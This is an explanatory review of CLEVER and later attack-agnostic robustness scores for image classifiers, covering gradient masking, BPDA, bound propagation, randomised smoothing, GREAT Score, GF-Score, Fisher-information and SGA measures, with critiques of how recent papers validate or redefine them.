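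The second kind of masking distorts the loss in a region close to the original image. Weng and colleagues argue that CLEVER probably avoids this problem because it samples many randomly altered images. This is plausible for some networks. Gomes plotted the loss of networks that had learned to mask their gradients, and found that it rose sharply near the image and then fell quickly. CLEVER's samples lie much further out, so they would mostly miss this region. But masking that extends across the whole ball CLEVER samples from would still make it overestimate robustness. Weng and colleagues report no experiment on this kind of masking in their reply.

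The third kind is a layer with no useful gradient, such as the staircase. Here Weng and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues developed for attacks. The program runs the network normally, rounding included, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unchanged. This works because h(x) is close to x. In general, BPDA can replace any such layer with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward pass too made their attacks much weaker or useless.

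Weng and colleagues add that CLEVER is for network designers, who know how their model processes its input. They associate Goodfellow's concern with attackers who cannot see inside the model and must estimate gradients from small changes in its output. This misses part of his argument, because the exact gradient of the staircase is zero at almost every point, however much the evaluator knows about the model.

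### The DenseNet test

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER with BPDA on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet network. They chose 100 random images, excluded those the network misclassified, and drew 200 batches of 1,024 samples for each score. One input transformation reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, which makes a staircase function with eight levels. The other was JPEG compression at quality 75. The table gives average l2 scores and distances.

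| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG | C&W distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so they did not make the model look more robust. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not increase the model's intrinsic robustness.

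That conclusion is reasonable, but the test provides little independent evidence for it. With BPDA, CLEVER measures the gradients of the original network at transformed images. The scores should therefore stay roughly the same whether or not the transformation helps, as stated in the notes to huanzhang12's code. The paper also gives only one C&W distance per target class and no scores without BPDA, which would have shown how badly masking affects CLEVER on a real network.

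The approximation can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a transformation turns every MNIST pixel black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. For a purely black and white image, this removes any l-infinity change smaller than 0.5, making the network robust to such changes. A score computed with BPDA would not reflect this robustness and could be far too low.

The opposite happens when rounding enlarges a change. Bit-depth reduction to 3 bits leaves a pixel value of 32 unchanged but turns 31 into 0, so lowering the pixel from 32 to 31 has the same effect as lowering it to 0. The transformed network may therefore have adversarial examples much closer to the input than the original network does, and BPDA does not account for them.

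Attacks can tolerate these errors because they test each candidate adversarial example on the real network. CLEVER has no such check because it estimates L directly from the approximate gradients.

### Masking that nobody knows about

BPDA works if the evaluator knows which layer masks the gradients and can approximate that layer well. It does not answer Goodfellow's point about silent failure, because designers don't always know that their model masks gradients. Networks can learn to do so during training without any layer being obviously responsible.

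The five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed are of limited use here, because they all come from running attacks or random searches for adversarial examples, so someone who runs only CLEVER sees none of them. They can also miss masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with a defence that adds random noise inside the network and passes the checklist. On a network for 100 ImageNet classes, the defence appeared to raise accuracy under projected gradient descent from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 62.7%, below that of the network without noise.

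Comparing CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant L with the slope of the margin between pairs of points in the sampling ball would catch its worst failures. If the margin changes by 1 between two points at distance 0.1, L must be at least 10, and any lower estimate is wrong. For the staircase, almost any two distant points would show that L is not zero. The check is weak against partial masking, because in high dimensions the slope between two random points is usually far below the true maximum.

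A proper experiment would use networks with adversarial examples at known distances. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to create them in order to test attacks:

1. Choose an image and a radius ε. Draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε and others on its surface.
2. Keep all the network's layers except the last.
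3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the surface points without error. Each surface point is now an adversarial example at distance ε.
4. Run the attack on the modified network. If it finds nothing within ε, it is too weak to support claims about the original network.

A random search also checks that the planted examples are not too easy to find. The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test.

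To test CLEVER, one team could build such networks with different kinds of masking, including partial masking and saturated sigmoid units, along with some unmasked networks. A second team, not told which networks were masked, would compute the scores and flag any it distrusted. Every score above ε would be wrong, and the share of these wrong scores that the second team flagged would show whether CLEVER's users can recognise masking. The researchers should also vary ε, because a method that always gave very low scores would never exceed it. The reply reports no such experiment.

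### Second-order CLEVER

*On Extensions of CLEVER* also introduces a version of the score that uses curvature. The original bound assumes that the margin could fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. The second-order bound starts from the actual slope at the image and limits how quickly that slope can change. In l2, let γ be the margin at the image, b the length of its gradient there, and a the greatest curvature in the ball. More precisely, a is the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the input. After a change of size r, the margin is at least

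γ − br − ½ar².

Setting this to zero gives the bound:

min((−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a, R).

For the margin x² − 1 at x = 3, the value γ is 8, the slope b is 6 and the second derivative a is 2. The second-order bound is about 1.12, compared with a true distance of 2. The original formula gives at most 1 at any radius, and 0.5 at CLEVER's usual radius of 5. The second-order bound is the same at every radius because the curvature is constant.

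For a neural network, a is unknown, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from random samples with extreme value theory, as CLEVER does for L. They compared the two scores on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with smooth tanh units, using 100 batches of 200 samples.

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | C&W distance | Images with higher second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 82% |
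| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 | 46% |

The second-order score was higher on average only for the runner-up class. Weng and colleagues suggest it is probably more accurate wherever it is higher, because all the average scores are below the attack's distances. They may be right, but underestimating the curvature can also raise the score, and the study had no exact distances to compare with.

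The second-order theorem requires a twice-differentiable margin, which rules out ReLU networks. Their curvature is zero except at the kinks, so random samples would give a curvature estimate of a = 0. The formula then reduces to the margin divided by the gradient norm at the image, which can exceed the true distance. With a staircase in front of the network, the sampled gradients and curvature are both zero, so the second-order score is also R.

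## What is used in CLEVER's place, and where is CLEVER still used?

Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER for networks on which proofs were too slow or too weak to be useful. Proof methods have since improved and now serve part of that purpose. Researchers have also proposed attack-agnostic scores that take less computation, most of which they test by how well they rank models. CLEVER is still available in a software library and still appears as a comparison in papers, sometimes with a definition that has little to do with the original.

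### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Fast-Lin, one of the proof methods that Weng and colleagues compared with CLEVER, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced later in 2018, lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, searches for the slopes that give the best bound. If that bound is still too weak, it splits the problem into cases.

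A tiny network with one input shows what each step adds. Let the margin be

g(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.5x),

and start at x = 0. For positive x the margin is 1 − 0.5x, so the minimal adversarial distance is 2. Within a radius r, the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative.

1. With parallel lines, ReLU(x) is at least 0.5x and ReLU(1.5x) is at most 0.75x + 0.75r. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.25x − 0.75r, which is lowest at x = r, where it equals 1 − r. This certifies a distance of 1.
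2. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0.75 cancels the x terms and leaves 1 − 0.75r, which certifies 1.33.
3. Splitting the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 makes both ReLUs linear in each case. The margin is at least 1 − 0.5r in the first case and equals 1 in the second, which certifies the exact distance of 2.

Splitting helps because the lines bound each ReLU separately, as if one could be on while the other was off. The number of cases can double with every split, so the program chooses the splits it estimates will help most and drops each case it has proved. A search over radii then gives a certified distance. If time runs out, the largest radius proved so far is still a valid lower bound.

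α,β-CROWN won the main annual competition for neural-network verifiers every year from 2021 to 2024, and it can handle networks with millions of parameters. The certified radii are usually small unless training has made the network easy to verify. With such training, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, certified about 63% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l-infinity radius of 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. The network for the larger radius classified only about 53% of unaltered images correctly.

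### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

One can also keep CLEVER's formula, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L, and build the network so that L has a known limit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* reviews ways to do this with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the l2 length of every change. One of them, the Cayley transform, starts with a square matrix B whose transpose is −B and computes

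(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The result is always orthogonal, so training can adjust B freely.

A ReLU never enlarges a change either, so the product of the layers' limits is 1, compared with about 793,000 for AlexNet. The margin between two classes can then change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so a margin of 0.7 certifies an l2 distance of about 0.5 after a single run of the network. However, designers have to build the network this way from the start, and the constraint tends to reduce accuracy.

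### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the method that Sun and colleagues studied, turns any network into a smoothed classifier, which returns the most common answer over many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise. It needs only the network's predictions, so it works for networks of any size. The certification has four steps:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies to find the most likely answer.
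2. Classify many new copies, typically 100,000, and count how often that answer appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence limit p on the probability of that answer.
4. If p is above one half, certify an l2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The formula follows from the worst case. If an answer has probability Φ(a), moving the image by a distance r can reduce this to Φ(a − r/σ) but no further. The probability stays above one half as long as r is less than σa. A more general version, which *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* quotes, also uses the probability of the runner-up class:

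(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and has a stated chance of error. In the experiments of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), who proved the formula, the chance of a wrong certificate was at most 0.1% per image. CLEVER also relies on random samples, but its error has no such limit because it estimates a maximum, which samples can miss. Smoothing estimates a proportion, which samples measure well.

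The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 the same label, p is about 0.99993 at this confidence level, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image-generation model to remove the noise before classification. The same certificates are weak in l-infinity. An ImageNet image of the usual size has 150,528 values, so changing every value by only about 0.0013, a third of one brightness level in a stored image, already reaches an l2 distance of 0.5.

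### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho proposed GREAT Score in 2024 as a fast measure for a whole model. Chen was also a co-author of the CLEVER paper. The test images come from a generative model, and each image scores

√(π/2) · max(probability of the correct class − highest other probability, 0).

GREAT Score is the average of the image scores. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 80% and the runner-up 15%, the image scores 1.253 × (0.80 − 0.15), or about 0.81. The method runs the classifier only once per image and needs no gradients.

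*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) describes each image's score as a certified lower bound on its minimal adversarial l2 distance. This cannot be true of every network. If an undefended CIFAR-10 network gives an image's correct class 95% probability and the runner-up 5%, the image would score 1.13, but attacks fool such networks at average distances of about 0.15 to 0.2.

GREAT Score also depends on the temperature that divides the model's logits. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised the score of one ImageNet model from 0.545 to 0.800. This changes none of the model's predictions, so all the minimal distances stay the same.

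The factor √(π/2) makes sense for a smoothed classifier, whose probabilities are averages over Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two of these probabilities can change by at most √(2/π) per unit of distance, a limit that ordinary networks don't have. Dividing the difference by this rate gives the formula.

### GF-Score

GF-Score splits the GREAT Score by class to check whether a model with a good average is weak on some class. It reports the lowest class score, the gap between the highest and lowest, a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality), and an adjusted score, which is the average minus half the gap. For one CIFAR-10 model, the class scores average 0.526 and range from 0.335 for cats to 0.654 for cars, a gap of 0.319, so the adjusted score is 0.526 − 0.5 × 0.319, or about 0.366.

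Shah and colleagues tested 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. "Cat" was the weakest class for 13 of the CIFAR-10 models. This may only mean that cats are hard to classify, since errors and low confidence reduce the score even without an attacker. Some of the differences between classes could also be chance. With 1,000 images per class on CIFAR-10, the paper's formula gives an error of up to 0.069 in each class score and up to twice that in the gap between two classes. For three of the models, that is larger than the gap itself. On ImageNet, with about 50 images per class, the error in each class score could be as large as about 0.41.

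The original version of GREAT Score used the C&W attack to choose the temperature. Shah and colleagues instead choose the temperature at which the models' ranking by score best matches their ranking by accuracy on unaltered images. They justify this by claiming that more robust models also tend to be more accurate, but the 2019 paper they cite for this is titled *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which suggests the opposite.

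They report that this calibration raised the rank correlation with RobustBench on CIFAR-10 from 0.662 to 0.871, where 1 means identical rankings. The individual scores in their appendix do not support the 0.871 figure. The uncalibrated scores do give 0.662, but the calibrated scores give only about 0.52. The model that RobustBench ranks 16th out of 17 has the fourth-highest calibrated score.

For the five ImageNet models, the correlation rose from 0.9 to 1. But these models rank in the same order by accuracy on unaltered images as they do on RobustBench, so matching the accuracy ranking was enough to produce a perfect correlation. The comparison also mixes norms, because the score is based on l2 distances and the RobustBench ranking uses l-infinity attacks.

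### A Fisher-information measure

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* looks at how quickly a model's output probabilities change near an image. It uses the Fisher information matrix,

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k and the gradients are with respect to the image. For a small change δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about ½δᵀF(x)δ. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore describes the most damaging direction. The paper averages either this eigenvalue or its reciprocal over 500 images. Neither average is a bound on the minimal adversarial distance.

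Making a classifier more confident can improve this measure even when the minimal adversarial distance stays the same, a weakness CLEVER avoids by using raw scores. With two classes, the eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇g‖², where p is the probability of the wrong class and g is the margin. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 2.5, this is about 0.07 × 25, or 1.75. Multiplying the raw scores by ten makes the classifier far more confident and reduces the eigenvalue to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, but the minimal adversarial distance is still 0.5. Defensive distillation, which made networks' raw scores about 80 times larger, would therefore look like an enormous improvement by this measure.

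The main test compares four CIFAR-10 networks after adversarial training with the C&W attack:

| Network | C&W success rate | PGD success rate | Average eigenvalue | Average reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 54.6% | 94.8% | 2.18 | 5.2 |
| ResNet18 | 23.0% | 89.2% | 0.77 | 124.6 |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.4% | 97.0% | 0.61 | 77.4 |
| VGG16 | 14.3% | 56.0% | 0.09 | 97,686 |

ViT-B-16 is more robust than ResNet18 by the average eigenvalue, but less robust by the average reciprocal. A few images with eigenvalues close to zero can dominate an average of reciprocals, which may explain VGG16's huge value. The paper's theoretical analysis ranked VGG16 as the second least robust design, but it was the most robust by every measure in the experiment.

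The attacks are also a weak point of comparison. The C&W attack ran for 20 steps with one penalty weight, whereas Carlini and Wagner ran up to 10,000 steps for each of several weights.

### Structural Gradient Alignment

Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, introduced, makes no attempt to estimate a distance. It is based on the hypothesis that robust models respond mainly to the visible structure of a picture, such as outlines, while fragile models respond to scattered pixels. The score for one picture takes four steps:

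1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the picture, using the model's own answer if there is no label.
2. Keep only the signs of the gradient's entries, or of the larger ones, and convert the result to a greyscale image.
3. Smooth both this image and the original picture, and mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Measure how well the two edge maps match.

One measure of the match is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A and B are the sets of marked pixels. If the picture has 100 edge pixels, the gradient has 80 and they share 45, the coefficient is 90 / 180, or 0.5. The other measure is SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, and some settings average the two. The model's score is the average over a few pictures, and these pictures can be unrelated to the model's task.

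Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, including ordinary classifiers and models that answer questions about pictures. They measured how often SGA ranked a pair of models in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack did. Random guessing would score 50%. With ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places, SGA averaged 83.7%. The best older method overall, which divides the margin by the gradient's size at the original image, averaged 74.3%.

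Much of that lead comes from the question-answering models, for which a margin between classes has no natural meaning. On classifiers alone, SGA averaged 87.3% and CLEVER 81.3%. The CLEVER runs apparently used ten batches of 50 points, or 500 gradients, compared with the original 512,000. Fitting a three-parameter curve to ten batch maxima is unlikely to give a stable endpoint.

SGA has 4,608 combinations of settings. The 83.7% agreement comes from choosing, for each set of photographs, the combination that spreads the models' scores furthest apart. Choosing with knowledge of the correct ranking raises the agreement to 97.8%. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of SGA's potential, but with so many combinations and only 5 to 14 models in each group, some combination might match that ranking closely by chance.

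Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries, which destroys any match with the picture's outlines, reduced average agreement to 62.1%. This supports the hypothesis. But agreement was still 88.8% on one group of classifiers, so SGA's ranking there depends largely on something other than structure.

None of the tests used a model known to mask its gradients. If the gradient is zero everywhere, its edge map is empty and the Dice coefficient is zero, so the model looks fragile. But SSIM counts areas that are empty in both maps as a perfect match, so the same model could score well on it.

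### What agreement with attacks can validate

The usual evidence for these scores is that they rank models in roughly the same order as an attack does, which is useful for saving computation. SGA took 18 seconds to score 14 classifiers on ten photographs, so a developer with hundreds of similar models could use it to decide which to attack first.

Agreement on rankings can't confirm a lower bound, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every GREAT Score by 100 would leave the rank correlation unchanged but make almost every claimed bound false.

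Agreement may also come from something simpler than robustness. Wang and colleagues list the ordinary accuracy of their 14 ImageNet classifiers, so we can check how well it predicts the PGD ranking:

| Ranking method | Agreement with PGD, face photographs | Agreement with PGD, place photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SGA, settings chosen by spread | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| SGA, settings chosen on other models | 79.1% | 81.4% |
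| CLEVER | 79.8% | 84.9% |
| Margin divided by gradient | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 78.0% | 78.0% |

Ordinary accuracy agrees with AutoAttack's ranking on 79% of model pairs, and on 87% if we leave out the one model without adversarial training. That is nearly as good as several of the scores, although accuracy contains no direct information about attacks. Accuracy requires labelled test images, which SGA does not. But a new score should agree with AutoAttack more often than accuracy does before anyone treats that agreement as evidence that the score measures robustness.

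Attack-agnostic scores were supposed to help with models on which attacks fail, but an attack's ranking is least reliable on those models. The most important limitation is therefore that testing a score only where attacks work well gives little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

When a score and an attack disagree, the correlation doesn't show which is right. PGD ranked one vision-language model first out of seven, with 30.4% robust accuracy, while SGA usually ranked it fifth. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different properties. A stronger attack could help decide between the rankings. If it left the other models' accuracy unchanged but cut this model's to between 3.5% and 8.4%, the figures for the models now in sixth and fifth place, SGA's fifth-place ranking would be correct. Otherwise, the question would remain open.

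### Where CLEVER is still used

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes CLEVER as `clever_t` for a chosen wrong class and `clever_u` for any wrong class. The user sets the number of batches, the batch size, the radius and the norm. By default, the functions draw every batch from a single pool of points, which is ten times the batch size regardless of the number of batches. For 500 batches of 1,024, this gives 10,240 different gradients instead of 512,000. The largest gradient in the pool appears in nearly a tenth of the batches, so the batch maxima are not independent, although extreme value theory assumes they are.

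An early large application of CLEVER was *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), by Su, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on CLEVER itself. They compared 18 ImageNet models using attacks and CLEVER, and found that the more accurate models tended to be less robust. None of these models had adversarial training, which may explain why RobustBench's models show the opposite pattern. GF-Score's method of choosing a temperature would have pushed the ranking of these 18 models in the wrong direction.

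Work from 2026 uses the name for several different calculations:

| Work | What it computes | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues (2018) | Margin divided by a fitted maximum gradient norm | 500 batches of 1,024 points, radius 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, adapted for models without classes | Apparently 10 batches of 50 points |
| *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* | Largest sampled gradient norm | 100 points, radius 0.1 |
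| *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* | Distance estimated from the slope and curvature at the image | None |
| Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* | Average distance between data samples | 100 samples per class |

In the Fisher-information study, a higher "CLEVER" value means a less robust model, because the study does not divide the margin by the gradient norm. Each input image to its networks consists of 150,528 numbers, so a change of l2 size 0.1 alters each number by about 0.0003 on average. The sampled images are almost identical to the original, so it is unsurprising that this measure ranks the four CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as the gradient at the original image does.

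*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* calls CLEVER "a reliable and well-established measure" of local robustness. It cites only the two papers by CLEVER's developers for this, although the comparisons with exact Lipschitz constants had found both large overestimates and large underestimates. It replaces CLEVER's sampling with one gradient and one curvature calculation, so its results do not test the original method.

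Raj and colleagues compared three types of program for detecting attacks on computer networks. For each class of traffic, they define the CLEVER score as

the average of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ over all pairs of 100 samples from that class.

This formula measures how spread out a class is, without using a margin, a gradient or a model. Every classifier therefore gets the same score on the same samples, even one that always gives the same answer. The score also doesn't reliably show how close a class is to a decision boundary, because a tightly packed class can be far from all the others and a widely spread one can overlap with its neighbours. The study nevertheless treats low scores as a sign that a class lies close to a boundary.

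The study pairs this with a "perturbability" score, which is essentially the same average taken over all the test samples of a class, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Raj and colleagues list the scores among their certified robustness metrics and apply them to a random forest and two neural networks. The original CLEVER would not give a meaningful score for a random forest, because the forest's output changes only in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.
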